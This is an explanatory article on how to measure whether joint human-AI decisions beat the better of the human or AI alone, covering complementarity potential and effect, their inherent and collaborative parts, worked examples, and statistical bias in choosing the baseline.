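# Measuring whether a joint human-AI decision beats the better of the two alone

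## What a joint decision is compared with

In human-AI decision-making, a person and an AI system both contribute to one decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, what a house will sell for, or whether a hotel review is genuine. Researchers mostly study questions that either could answer alone, and test whether using both makes the answer more accurate. Using both can also make the answer less accurate, because people sometimes reject correct advice or abandon their own correct answer for wrong advice. Whether a result counts as a gain or a loss depends on what it is compared with, and researchers have used different comparisons.

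Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) formally define the standard setting in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. A task consists of many instances, each a single case to decide, such as a house to value. The person and the AI each decide every instance alone. Someone or something then combines the two answers into a team decision, which may match one of them or neither. Each answer has a loss, which is its distance from the correct answer, so 0 is perfect. For a house price, the loss might be how many dollars the estimate is off by. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate, and an accuracy of 73% means an average loss of 0.27. Calculating the loss requires the correct answer, which may become known only after the decision.

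Suppose an estate agent and a pricing model both value the same hundred houses before they go on sale. The model misses the sale price by $20,000 on average and the agent by $30,000. The better member is whichever of the two has the lower average loss over the whole task, so here it is the model. One of the houses sells for $300,000. The model, which uses floor area and location, estimated $340,000, while the agent, who had seen a photograph of the kitchen, estimated $310,000. On this house the better member has the larger loss, $40,000 against $10,000, and a team decision halfway between the two estimates would have lost $25,000. Cases like this are the main reason to combine answers. If the model were closer on every house, picking between the two estimates could never improve on it.

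In most studies, the person sees the case and the AI's answer, sometimes with a confidence score or an explanation, and then makes the final decision. An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from between January 2020 and June 2023, and people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. One reason for this arrangement is that somebody has to be accountable for a diagnosis or a bail decision.

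A person and an AI can also reach a joint decision in other ways. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes research on delegation, where only one of the two makes the final judgement on each instance, and on fixed formulas, which weight the person and the AI the same way every time. An AI can also decide under human guidance. In one version of the stock-ordering game in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a language model placed the orders and a person could offer it strategic guidance every four periods. The same comparisons apply to all these methods, which makes the comparisons useful for choosing a method.

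### Three comparisons

L is the average loss over the task. The team does better than the person alone if L(team) < L(human), which is called augmentation. It does better than the AI alone if L(team) < L(AI). It does better than both if L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI)), which is called complementary team performance.

The last term goes back to Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in May 2021. They examined studies in which people decided better once an AI explained its recommendations. In all seven for which they could list full figures, the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one of them, the average error in predicting house prices was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model's help, and $200,000 for the model alone. Where a paper reported several experiments,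 Bansal and colleagues picked the one in which the person and the AI were closest in skill. They argued for the stricter comparison on the grounds that a rational developer would deploy a team only if it adds something.

Other authors call complementarity "synergy". Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note the equivalence in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, and Campagner and colleagues use the two words interchangeably. Joint decisions often beat people alone (augmentation) without beating the better of the human and the AI (synergy). In all seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, clinicians' final decisions were more accurate than their unaided ones, but in only three were they also more accurate than the AI. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, teams on average also beat people alone but did worse than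 the better member working alone.

Beating the better member is still only a relative improvement. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, an unskilled person and an inaccurate system can manage it by being less bad together than either is alone. The test also doesn't measure the size of the gain or the time and attention it required. A clinic that doubles its reading time to gain half a percentage point in accuracy passes, and so does one that halves its errors with no extra time or attention.

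The comparison also depends on whose performance counts as "the human". Experiments usually report group averages, and a team average can exceed both the human average and the AI's score even when few participants outperformed both the AI and what they would have achieved alone. This can happen if weak participants copy the AI while strong ones ignore it. Baek and colleagues therefore define an individual version, in which a person's result with the AI has to exceed both their own solo result and the AI's. A hospital deciding how one radiologist should work needs the individual version. It is much harder to measure, because an experiment that tests each person only alone or only with the AI can't show how that person would have done in the other condition.

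### Hotel reviews and bird images

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). In one task, people judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels came from real guests or from writers paid to invent them. In the other, they chose which of ten species a pictured bird belonged to. The design was otherwise the same.

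Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 online workers and assigned 25 to each combination of task and condition (there was a third task, on satellite images). Each person judged 30 instances. One group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answer, and a third saw the AI's answer plus, on the ten instances of kinds where the AI was weak, a note saying how often it was right about that kind. The AI was a mock-up with planned mistakes. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary instances, 2 of 5 of one difficult kind and 1 of 5 of another, or 22 of 30 (73%) overall. The experimenters chose this accuracy, so it isn't evidence of what AI systems could do in 2023 or can do now.

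The table sets the two results beside two from the list that Bansal and colleagues compiled.

| Task | Reported by | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus human | Team minus better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Bird images | Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Income category | Bansal and colleagues | 65% | 75% | 73% | +8 | −2 |
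| Nutrition prediction | Bansal and colleagues | 46% | 75% | 74% | +28 | −1 |

The team did better than unaided people on all four tasks, and its gain was largest on nutrition. But on every task except the one about birds, the AI alone would have made fewer mistakes than the team. Someone who looked only at the gain over unaided people would therefore use the team on three tasks where the AI alone is better.

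The satellite images, which Vaccaro and colleagues leave out of their illustration, show that comparing the team only with the AI can also mislead. People working alone got about 90% of the images right, and the AI got 73%. Seeing the AI's answers made no significant difference to people's accuracy, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that people with the AI did much better than the AI alone, even though they did not do significantly better than people without it.

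The satellite-image result also complicates Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation for the other two tasks. They hypothesize that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at telling when to trust it, which would explain why human involvement helped with birds and hurt with reviews. But people were further ahead of the AI on the satellite images than on the birds, and working with the AI produced no gain. Cabrera and colleagues think this is because people at 90% accuracy had few errors left for a much weaker system to fix and caught its mistakes without prompting. Both accounts could be right, and three tasks are too few to distinguish between them.

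The bird result is less certain than the round numbers make it look. The team figures appear to come from the third group, which had notes on the AI's weak spots. People who saw the AI's answers without the notes did not significantly outperform unaided people on either task. The 95% interval for the third group's gain on birds runs from 0 to 16 points. Cabrera and colleagues also told everyone who saw the AI that it was 90% accurate. They argue that this should not affect the comparison between conditions, since both groups with the AI heard the same figure. That is a fair point about comparing the conditions, but it doesn't show how either team would have compared with the AI alone if people had heard the true figure.

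Two common mistakes keep a human-AI team from performing as well as it could. Over-reliance is following the AI's answer when it is wrong and the person's own judgement would have been better. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct AI answer for a worse one.

Both mistakes appear in these experiments. The AI correctly identified two similar woodpeckers only one time in five. People who saw its answers without a warning did worse on these birds than people with no AI, which is over-reliance. The warning removed this disadvantage. The hotel reviews show under-reliance. Each review is either genuine or invented, so overriding the AI always turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Copying the AI throughout would have scored 73%, but participants averaged 69%, so in every thirty reviews they must have changed about one more answer from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

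### When beating the person alone is enough

Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as the right measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. In these cases a person will make the decision however well the AI performs alone, so the only choice is whether that person uses the AI.

California enacted a law in 2026, AB 1979, that keeps professional judgement with the clinician, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an article on a physician's blog. The European Union's restriction is broader. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes a general ban on decisions that a machine makes alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The European Commission has proposed to loosen the ban. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace a right not to be subject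 to such decisions with a provision on when they are allowed.

Even under a rule that a person must decide, the AI's own score is worth recording, because the gap between it and the team's score is the accuracy lost by following the rule. If such a rule applied to the hotel reviews, the loss would be four points. Legislators may well think that loss is justified by having someone to hold responsible, but they should know about it.

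Some outcomes have no AI-alone figure. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, gives human learning as an example. If the aim is for a student to play better chess, the engine's own strength is irrelevant, and the only test is whether the student improves more than with unassisted study. The survey adds that such an improvement should not be called synergy.

Where the law lets an AI act alone, augmentation is the wrong test, because showing that doctors do better with the AI than without it doesn't settle whether the doctor should be involved. The rules on when an AI may act alone are changing. Utah has already let an AI system renew prescriptions. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that a state office posted draft legislation in November 2026 that distinguishes assistive systems, which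 take no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision", from autonomous ones, which diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

A common reply is that the person should stay even if the AI is better on average, because the AI may still make an occasional disastrous error that a person would catch. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about radiology and bail, and count it as another reason to use augmentation. It seems at least as much a reason to change the loss, because an error rate counts a missed tumour the same as a needless follow-up scan. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest a loss that weights each mistake by the harm it does. Under that loss, a team that prevents the rare disasters can beat the better member alone, and a team that fails to prevent them can no longer be justified by this argument.

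## How the potential and the realised gain are calculated

Complementary team performance is a pass-or-fail test, so Hemmer and colleagues add two quantities to measure the size of the possible and realised gains. The complementarity potential is the loss when the better member works alone. The complementarity effect is how much of that loss the team removes.

Let l_H be the person's loss on one instance when deciding alone, l_AI the AI's loss, and l_I the team's (I stands for the integrated decision). The capitals L_H, L_AI and L_I are the averages of these losses over all the instances in the task. Then:

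CP = min(L_H, L_AI)

CE = min(L_H, L_AI) − L_I

The potential (CP) is the better member's average loss, because a perfect team would have a loss of 0. The effect (CE) is positive if the team beats both members, zero if it matches the better one, and negative if it does worse than the better one. In the house-price example, the pricing model was the better member, so the potential is its average miss of $20,000. If the model and the estate agent together missed by an average of $17,000, the effect would be $3,000, or 15% of the potential.

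"Potential" is a slightly misleading name, because it is larger when both members perform badly and largest when both get every answer wrong. Some of it may also be unattainable, since nobody can predict a sale price to the dollar. It is safest to read the potential as an upper limit on the gain.

### Why the two parts add up

Hemmer and colleagues divide the potential into an inherent part, which someone could capture by always picking the better of the two answers, and a collaborative part, which would remain even then. If the AI is the better member, the formulas are:

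CP_inh = average of max(0, l_AI − l_H)

CP_coll = average of min(l_H, l_AI)

The expression max(0, l_AI − l_H) is how much lower the loss on an instance would have been with the person's answer than with the AI's. It is 0 wherever the AI's answer was at least as close as the person's. If the person is the better member, l_H and l_AI swap places in the first formula, and the second formula stays the same.

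The saving and the remainder add up to the AI's loss on every instance. Where the person is closer, the saving is l_AI − l_H and the remainder is l_H. Where the AI is closer or the two tie, the saving is 0 and the remainder is l_AI. The averages of the two parts therefore sum to L_AI, which is the potential. On the house that sold for $300,000, the model's $40,000 error consists of $30,000 that the agent's answer would have saved and $10,000 that neither answer could have saved.

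Calculating the total potential requires only two averages, but splitting it into its parts requires the human's and the AI's answers to the same instances. Khosravi and Huo (2026) note in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* that some coding benchmarks publish one overall score each for people, the AI agent and the two together. These scores are enough to calculate the potential and the effect, but not how much of the potential is inherent.

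### An example with 25 instances

Hemmer and colleagues illustrate the measure with a made-up task of 25 instances, each with one correct answer. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. That leaves 8 that only the AI gets wrong, 10 that only the person gets wrong, and 2 that both get right.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2 | 10 | 12 |
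| AI wrong | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The AI is the better member, so the potential is its 13 errors, or an average loss of 0.52. The person gets 8 of those 13 right, which is the inherent part of the potential, and both get the other 5 wrong, which is the collaborative part. The 10 instances that only the person gets wrong add nothing to the potential, because the AI already has them right. However, a team that follows the person on those instances will make errors the AI alone would have avoided.

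Suppose the two work together and make 9 errors. The effect is 13 − 9 = 4 errors, which is 31% of the potential. This is a net figure, so a team that fixed 4 of the AI's errors and added none would score the same as one that fixed 8 and added 4. Hemmer and colleagues therefore split the effect as well.

The inherent part depends on how many instances both members get wrong. If one makes 13 errors and the other 15 on the same 25 instances, they must both be wrong on at least 3 and can both be wrong on at most 13. The inherent part can therefore be anywhere from 10 errors down to none, even with the same accuracy for each member and the same total potential. This makes it hard to judge from the two solo accuracies alone whether combining the answers is worth trying.

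### A limit on picking one of the two answers

Some arrangements only ever use one of the two answers. Delegation works like this, and so does any rule that accepts the AI's answer above some confidence level and the person's otherwise. On each instance such a team can at best match the closer answer, so l_I is never below min(l_H, l_AI). Averaged over the task, L_I is never below CP_coll. It follows that:

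CE = CP − L_I ≤ CP − CP_coll = CP_inh

A team that can only pick one of the two answers therefore cannot gain more than the inherent potential. In the example, it would make at least 5 errors, so its effect could not exceed 8.

Someone considering delegation can calculate the limit on the gain before anyone builds the system, using past cases with known outcomes and an independent answer from each member on every case. If the inherent part is one percentage point, no selection rule can gain more than that.

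Averaging the two members' estimates can be more accurate than picking the better one, but only if one is too high and the other too low. Both estimates for the $300,000 house were too high, at $340,000 and $310,000, so any average of them would have missed by at least $10,000. If the agent had said $270,000 instead of $310,000, the midpoint would have been $305,000, closer than either estimate.

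Discussion can also produce an answer that neither member started with. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer, when the patient has a benign tumour. If the radiologist learns which regions of the scan influenced the AI's finding, or the AI receives the patient's history, the two may reach the right diagnosis. This is harder with a yes-or-no question. If both members gave the same wrong answer, the team would have to reject the only answer proposed, and would usually need new information to do so.

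### Where the differences come from

If the person and the AI always gave the same answer, the inherent potential would be zero. Hemmer and colleagues trace differences between the person's and the AI's answers to two sources.

Information asymmetry means that one member has information the other lacks. A radiologist may have talked to the patient or read the medical records, while the AI has only the pixels of the scan. The machine can also be the one with more information, as when a driver-assistance system uses laser sensors that the driver can't access.

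Capability asymmetry means a person and an AI model process the same information differently. A person can learn a task from a few examples and draws on a general understanding of the physical and social world. An AI model typically needs far more examples, but it can detect very small variations in the data and process much more data than a person can.

Differences in information and ability can favour opposite sides. A radiologist may know more about the patient, but the AI may still be right more often because it makes better use of the scan. Hemmer and colleagues tested each difference in a separate experiment, one on house prices and one on distorted photographs.

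They present both asymmetries as sources of the whole potential, but the formulas suggest that increasing an asymmetry can change how the potential is divided without raising the total. Suppose developers retrain an AI so that it makes the same number of errors, but on instances that people find easy. If the AI remains the better member, its average loss and the total potential stay the same, while the inherent part grows and the collaborative part shrinks by the same amount. This is still an improvement, because picking the right answer out of two is usually easier than finding one that neither member had. If the person is the better member, giving them more information can even reduce the total potential, because they then make fewer errors alone.

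### Choosing the better member from noisy data

L_H and L_AI are usually estimated from a limited sample of instances, and the lower of two noisy estimates tends to be too low. If the person and the AI are equally good, one will still score better in any sample by luck. The formula uses that lucky score as the baseline, so it makes the effect look too small.

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the best of several unbiased scores overstates the true best on average, unless the truly best option is certain to score highest. For two equally able members measured independently, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of s each, the overstatement is about 0.56s. The higher score equals the midpoint of the two scores plus half the gap between them, so the overstatement is half the average gap. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation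 of √2 × s, so the average gap is √2 × s × √(2/π), or about 1.13s, and half of that is 0.56s.

If the 25 instances above were a sample from a longer stream of cases, the standard error of each member's score would be about 2.5 errors. For two equally able members, the baseline would show about 1.4 too few errors, a large bias compared with a measured effect of 4. With a hundred times as many instances, the bias in the error rate would be a tenth as large.

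The bias also depends on whether the two members find the same instances hard. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an example by James Smith and Robert Winkler in which two equally good options each score either high or low by chance. If the scores are independent, at least one is high 75% of the time, so the winner's score usually overstates its quality. If the scores always match, both are high half the time and both are low half the time, and the bias disappears. If they are negatively correlated, the bias is larger than if they are independent. This is a problem for research on complementarity, because a person and an AI who err on different instances have the most inherent potential and also the most biased baseline.

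A real difference in ability makes the bias smaller, because luck is then less likely to decide which member scores better. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulated a choice among three options. When all three were equally good, the winner's score exceeded its true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This excess fell to 0.54 when the options were one standard deviation apart and to 0.21 when they were two apart. Their original paper had given 0.22 and 0.05 for these last two figures because of a mistake in the simulation. The complementarity effect uses the truly better member as its baseline, rather than the one that scored higher, and the bias relative to that baseline shrinks faster as the difference in ability grows.

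The usual remedy is to choose the better member on one set of instances and score it on another. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes this procedure and improves it by swapping the two sets, repeating the calculation and averaging the results. Choosing on separate data removes the bias if the members are equally able, but van Hasselt shows that it otherwise causes a bias in the other direction, because the worse member will sometimes score higher on the first set and be chosen. The baseline then looks too weak and the effect too large.

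The table gives the size of both biases for two members with independent, normally distributed errors, where s is the standard error of each member's score on all the data. A plus sign means the baseline looks too good.

| True gap between the members | Choose and score on the same data | Choose on one half, score on the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.56s | 0 |
| s | +0.20s | −0.31s |
| 2s | +0.05s | −0.32s |

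Splitting the data in half is therefore a poor idea unless the members perform almost equally well. Van Hasselt also reports that no method is unbiased in every case. But separate data gives an unbiased score for the chosen member, which may be what matters in practice. For example, if a clinic has decided from a pilot study that it would run the AI alone if it didn't use the team, it needs to know whether the team beats that AI.

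Khosravi and Huo require the team to beat the person alone and, separately, the AI alone, each with a one-sided 95% confidence bound above zero, so they never have to choose the better member. Running two tests doesn't call for a stricter threshold here. If the team fails to beat one of the members, that comparison will come out wrongly positive at most about 5% of the time, and requiring the other to be positive too cannot make a false claim more likely. The method tests only whether there is a gain. Reporting the smaller of the two measured differences as the size of the effect brings back the original bias.

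They applied both comparisons to data from two medical studies, one on chest X-rays and one on melanoma, with six settings and 8,723 readings in total. The loss was the squared gap between the stated probability of disease and the truth. On average, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone in all six settings. For melanoma with plain AI support, clinicians gained 0.084 over unaided clinicians and fell 0.021 short of the AI.

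Once a hospital has adopted a joint arrangement, it sees only the team's results, so to measure the baseline L_H it has to pay a clinician to read cases again without the AI. Khosravi and Huo propose redoing a random selection of cases. A case is more likely to be redone if its missing result is hard to predict, if the comparison it is used in is close to failing, and if redoing it is cheap. They fill in the remaining results with predictions and use the redone cases to correct these. Each redone case is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a case with a one-in-five chance counts five times. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

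In simulations where the team truly beat both members and one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, this method detected the gain 77% of the time. With the same budget, a standard method that ignores how close each comparison is to failing detected it 65% of the time. When the two comparisons were about equally hard, this method detected the gain less often than the standard one (39% against 44%).

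Hemmer and colleagues choose the better member, human or AI, once for a whole group of participants, so their effect can be positive when the individual version from Baek and colleagues is zero. Suppose the AI errs on 30% of cases, one person on 10% and another on 50%. The strong person ignores the AI and the weak one copies it. The two people's average error rate is 30% alone, the same as the AI's, and 20% with the AI available, so the group effect is 10 points. The effect for each individual is zero. An organisation could get the same result by having the strong person work alone and giving the weak person's cases to the AI.

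### Comparing designs with different potentials

The share of the potential that a team realises, such as the 31% in the example, can be used to rank designs if they have the same potential. Two interfaces for the same clinicians and the same AI are measured against the same better member, so the interface with the larger share also has the larger effect and leads to fewer errors.

The share of the potential that is realised can mislead when comparing different AIs. Suppose a hospital tests two systems on the same 100 scans. System A alone makes 40 errors, fewer than the radiologists do, and radiologists using it make 28. The effect is 12 fewer errors, or 30% of the potential. System B alone makes 10 errors, and radiologists using it make 9, so the effect is 1 fewer error, or 10% of the potential. System A has both the larger share and the larger effect, but choosing it would mean 19 more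 wrong diagnoses per 100 scans.

The share of the inherent part that people realise can mislead in the same way. If people avoid 3 of 4 avoidable errors, and then 5 of 10 after receiving extra information, their share falls from 75% to 50% even though they avoid more errors. Shares are also unstable when the potential is small. If the AI makes only one error in the whole test, a single decision moves the share by 100 percentage points.

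The team's own loss, L_I, is the better guide for choosing between arrangements, when compared on the same instances with the loss of every alternative, including each member alone. The effect then shows whether the team with the lowest loss is worth having. At System B's hospital, this depends on whether preventing one error in a hundred scans justifies the radiologists' time.

### Objections from epistemology

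Ferrario and colleagues raise four objections to using complementarity as the standard for human-AI decisions.

They argue that the concept lacks a clear theoretical basis. The two asymmetries come from a general model of input, processing and output that researchers apply to many kinds of technology. That model doesn't explain how a person and an AI compare and reconcile their answers, or distinguish between choosing one of those answers and working out a new one.

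Their next objection is that complementarity can only be established once the correct answers are known. It can't help a doctor decide whether to trust the AI about a current patient, and if the correct answer were already available, nobody would need the AI. A past gain also doesn't show how long the gain will last as the AI is updated, the cases change and people learn.

The other two objections are the limits already noted. Complementarity measures only relative accuracy, and it shows whether there is a gain but not its size or cost. Ferrario and colleagues add that a team can perform well overall while making most of its errors on one group of patients.

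Ferrario and colleagues say that the literature currently leaves out the size of the gain. A graded effect answers this complaint, which is unfair to Hemmer and colleagues because they had already published a formula for the size. In an appendix, Ferrario and colleagues use the same formula as CE to define a "gross complementarity gain" for cases where the team beats both members. They also say that replacing the verdict with a continuous measure would leave their core argument unchanged, and they are right on most of the other points. An effect of 4 errors in 25 still describes past cases and doesn't explain how the team achieved it.

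The graded measure helps more with relative accuracy than they acknowledge. Because L_I = CP − CE, publishing both the potential and the effect also reveals the team's absolute loss. Readers can then tell apart a team that cuts the error rate from 44% to 40% and one that cuts it from 5% to 1%. Researchers can also calculate the effect separately for each group of patients, though the overall figure gives them no reason to.

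To account for the cost of working together, Ferrario and colleagues subtract λ × c from the gain, where c is that cost and λ is the smallest gain per unit of cost that the institution will accept. In the 25-instance example, the team saves 0.16 errors per case. If working together takes two extra minutes per case, the team saves 0.08 errors per extra minute, which is enough if λ is 0.05 but not if it is 0.1.

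Ferrario and colleagues treat the interaction as resource-intensive, so they suggest that hospitals would set λ high. This is doubtful as a general rule, because although clinicians' scarce time is a reason to raise λ, the serious harm from a missed tumour is a reason to lower it. Two hospitals with identical results could reasonably disagree about whether to keep the team, so Ferrario and colleagues suggest that anyone who calls a gain efficient should report and justify the λ they used.

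To address the problem of timing, they treat past gains as evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside other evidence such as validation, staff training and monitoring after updates. They do not require complementarity. If an AI had never made an error on a task, the potential would be zero and no team could beat it, yet a patient would have good reason to accept the answer of a doctor who simply followed the AI.

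## Four outcomes on a single instance, and where losses enter

Hemmer and colleagues split the complementarity effect into its inherent and collaborative parts by comparing the losses of the AI, the person and the team on each instance. The baseline is always the member that does better over the whole task, even on instances where the other member was closer. In their illustrations the AI is the better member, so the team gains on an instance when its loss is smaller than the AI's.

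They describe four scenarios. Imagine houses that are each worth $700,000.

In scenario 1, the team is closer than the AI but no closer than the person (l_AI > l_I ≥ l_H). If the AI estimates $600,000, the person $650,000 and the team $625,000, the AI misses by $100,000 and the team by $75,000, a gain of $25,000. The whole gain is inherent, because adopting the person's answer would have achieved at least as much. The inherent potential on this house was $50,000, so the team realised half of it. A team estimate of $650,000 would have realised all of it.

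In scenario 2, the person is again closer than the AI, and the team is closer than both (l_AI > l_H > l_I). The AI estimates $600,000, the person $780,000 and the team $690,000. The team misses by $10,000, which is $90,000 less than the AI. Switching to the person's answer would have reduced the error by $20,000, so $20,000 of the gain is inherent. The other $70,000 is collaborative, because neither individual answer was as close as the team's.

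In scenario 3, the team does worse than both members, and the person was the closer of the two (l_I > l_AI > l_H). The AI and the person give the same estimates of $600,000 and $780,000, but this time the person decides the AI has overlooked something and raises the final figure to $850,000. The team misses by $150,000, $50,000 more than the AI. The inherent effect is zero and the collaborative effect is −$50,000. Hemmer and colleagues describe this as a case where "the collaboration actually worsens the outcome". The team also does $70,000 worse than the person would have done alone, but the formula doesn't count this because the AI is the baseline.

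In scenario 4, the AI is closer than the person, and the team is closer than both (l_H > l_AI > l_I). The AI estimates $650,000, the person $800,000 and the team $725,000. Switching from the AI's answer to the person's would have increased the error, so there was no inherent potential. The team's error is still $25,000 smaller than the AI's, and this gain is entirely collaborative.

### The formulas and a fifth case

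Let l_B be the loss of the better member over the whole task and l_O the loss of the other member, both on the instance in question. The inherent part of the effect on that instance is:

- l_B − l_I, if l_B > l_I ≥ l_O
- l_B − l_O, if l_B > l_O > l_I
- 0 otherwise

The collaborative part is:

- min(l_H, l_AI) − l_I, if the team's loss is smaller than both individual losses
- l_B − l_I, if the team's loss is larger than the better member's
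- 0 otherwise

CE_inh and CE_coll are the averages of these amounts over all instances, and they add up to CE.

The inherent part is the team's improvement on the better member's answer, up to the point where the team matches the other member's answer. Any further improvement is collaborative. If the team does worse than the better member, the whole shortfall enters the collaborative part as a negative value, so the inherent part is never negative.

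Three unequal losses can be ordered in six ways, and the four scenarios cover four of them. In the other two, the AI is closer than the person and the team does worse than the AI. For example, suppose the AI estimates $650,000, the person $600,000 and the team $625,000. The AI misses by $50,000 and the team by $75,000, so the collaborative effect is −$25,000. If the team had estimated $550,000, it would have been further off than either member, and the effect would have been −$100,000. The formula applies to both orders.

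The table shows all five houses, in thousands of dollars.

| Case | AI | Person | Team | AI's loss | Person's loss | Team's loss | Inherent effect | Collaborative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 600 | 650 | 625 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Scenario 2 | 600 | 780 | 690 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Scenario 3 | 600 | 780 | 850 | 100 | 80 | 150 | 0 | −50 |
| Scenario 4 | 650 | 800 | 725 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
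| AI closer, team worse than AI | 650 | 600 | 625 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 0 | −25 |
| Average | | | | 80 | 82 | 67 | 9 | 4 |

The five houses together form a small task on which the AI alone does slightly better than the human alone. The effect is 80 − 67 = 13, of which 9 is inherent and 4 is collaborative.

The missing case matters because it is probably the most common way to lose accuracy when the AI is the better member. Hemmer and colleagues nearly acknowledge it in an earlier version of their article, where they write that every instance on which the person is less accurate than the AI and fails to improve on its answer counts against the collaborative part. That is slightly too strong, because a person who adopts the AI's answer scores zero. Hemmer and colleagues also note that people tend to choose a figure between their own estimate and the AI's, which pushes the collaborative part below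 zero. It was negative in both of their experiments.

The first and last houses in the table show how much the classification depends on who gave which estimate. On both, one member estimated $600,000, the other estimated $650,000, and the team split the difference. This compromise counts as an inherent gain of $25,000 when the person was closer, but as a collaborative loss of $25,000 when the AI was closer. A person who always splits the difference would therefore appear both good at using individual answers and bad at collaborating.

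### When answers are right or wrong

If an answer can only be right or wrong, each loss is 0 or 1, so three different losses can't occur on one instance. This rules out Scenario 3, since a team can't be more wrong than an AI that is already wrong. The team does worse than its better member only on instances where that member was right and the team was wrong. When the better member was wrong, a correct team answer is an inherent gain if the other member was right and a collaborative gain if both were wrong.

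We can now finish the example with 25 instances, in which the AI alone makes 13 errors, the person alone makes 15 and the team makes 9. Hemmer and colleagues suppose the following breakdown of the team's answers.

| Individual answers | Instances | Team right | Team wrong | Contribution to the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person right | 8 | 3 | 5 | +3 inherent |
| Both wrong | 5 | 3 | 2 | +3 collaborative |
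| AI right | 12 | 10 | 2 | −2 collaborative |
| Total | 25 | 16 | 9 | +4 |

The inherent effect is 3 out of a possible 8, and the collaborative effect is 3 − 2 = 1 out of a possible 5. The total effect is their sum, 4.

### Why gross gains and losses belong in the results

The collaborative effect of 1 is the team's gains minus its losses. The team solved three problems that both members had got wrong, but it got two wrong that the AI had right. A team that solved only one of the five hard problems and spoiled no correct answers would have the same published figures: an inherent effect of 3, a collaborative effect of 1 and 9 errors.

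The team that spoiled two answers might benefit from a rule requiring a second opinion before anyone overrides the AI. Without those two errors, it would have seven left. The same rule would only slow down the team that never spoiled an answer. That team would do better to look at the nine errors it still makes, all of which the AI made too.

The gross figures also affect how certain the net result is. If the 25 instances are a random sample from a longer stream of cases, six gains and two losses give a net effect of 4 with a standard error of about 2.7, while four gains and no losses give the same net effect with a standard error of about 1.8. Readers can't calculate the standard error from the net figure alone.

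Gains and losses may also affect different groups of patients. The three solved problems might all concern common conditions, and the two spoiled answers a rare one. A hospital could reasonably refuse that exchange even though it reduces total errors.

The calculation for numerical estimates is just as simple:

gross gain = average of max(0, l_B − l_I)

gross loss = average of max(0, l_I − l_B)

Over the five houses, the gross gain averages $28,000 and the gross loss $15,000, for a net effect of $13,000. The collaborative part alone averages $19,000 in gains and $15,000 in losses, but its net of $4,000 makes it look as though very little happened. Researchers who can calculate the two parts of the effect already have the data to calculate the gross gains and losses.

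Researchers need to calculate gains and losses for each decision before averaging over participants. Suppose two people value the same $700,000 house with help from an AI that estimates $650,000. One settles on $690,000 and the other on $610,000. Their average error is $50,000, the same as the AI's, so comparing the averages would show no gain and no loss, even though one person did $40,000 better than the AI and the other did $40,000 worse.

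Gross losses also have a drawback, because readers may assume that every loss was avoidable. Often the same willingness to override the AI produces both the gains and the losses, and a person who never overrides it has neither. The person in the example may have been unable to correct the six answers without also spoiling the two. Only testing a rule can show whether it would prevent the losses while keeping the gains.

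### Testing the labels on teams that work in a known way

Hemmer and colleagues describe an "inherent" gain as one that comes from an individual member's superior answer, and a "collaborative" gain as one that is possible only if the members interact and learn from each other. These descriptions refer to how the team reached its answer, but the formulas contain only losses. One way to test the labels is to apply the formulas to teams whose method is known. Hemmer and colleagues do not run these tests, but the results follow directly from their definitions.

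A team can show a collaborative gain even if neither member learns anything from the other. In scenario 2, the team's estimate of $690,000 is the average of the members' estimates, $600,000 and $780,000. In scenario 4, the team's estimate of $725,000 is the average of $650,000 and $800,000. A spreadsheet that averaged the person's and the AI's estimates would therefore produce the same collaborative gains of $70,000 and $25,000, even if the two never saw each other's answers.

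These gains arise because one estimate was too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancelled. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this "bracketing" the truth. They point out that if two judges' estimates bracket the truth even once, averaging them must be more accurate than the average judge under standard measures such as absolute error. This is a weaker result than a collaborative gain, which requires beating the better judge on an instance.

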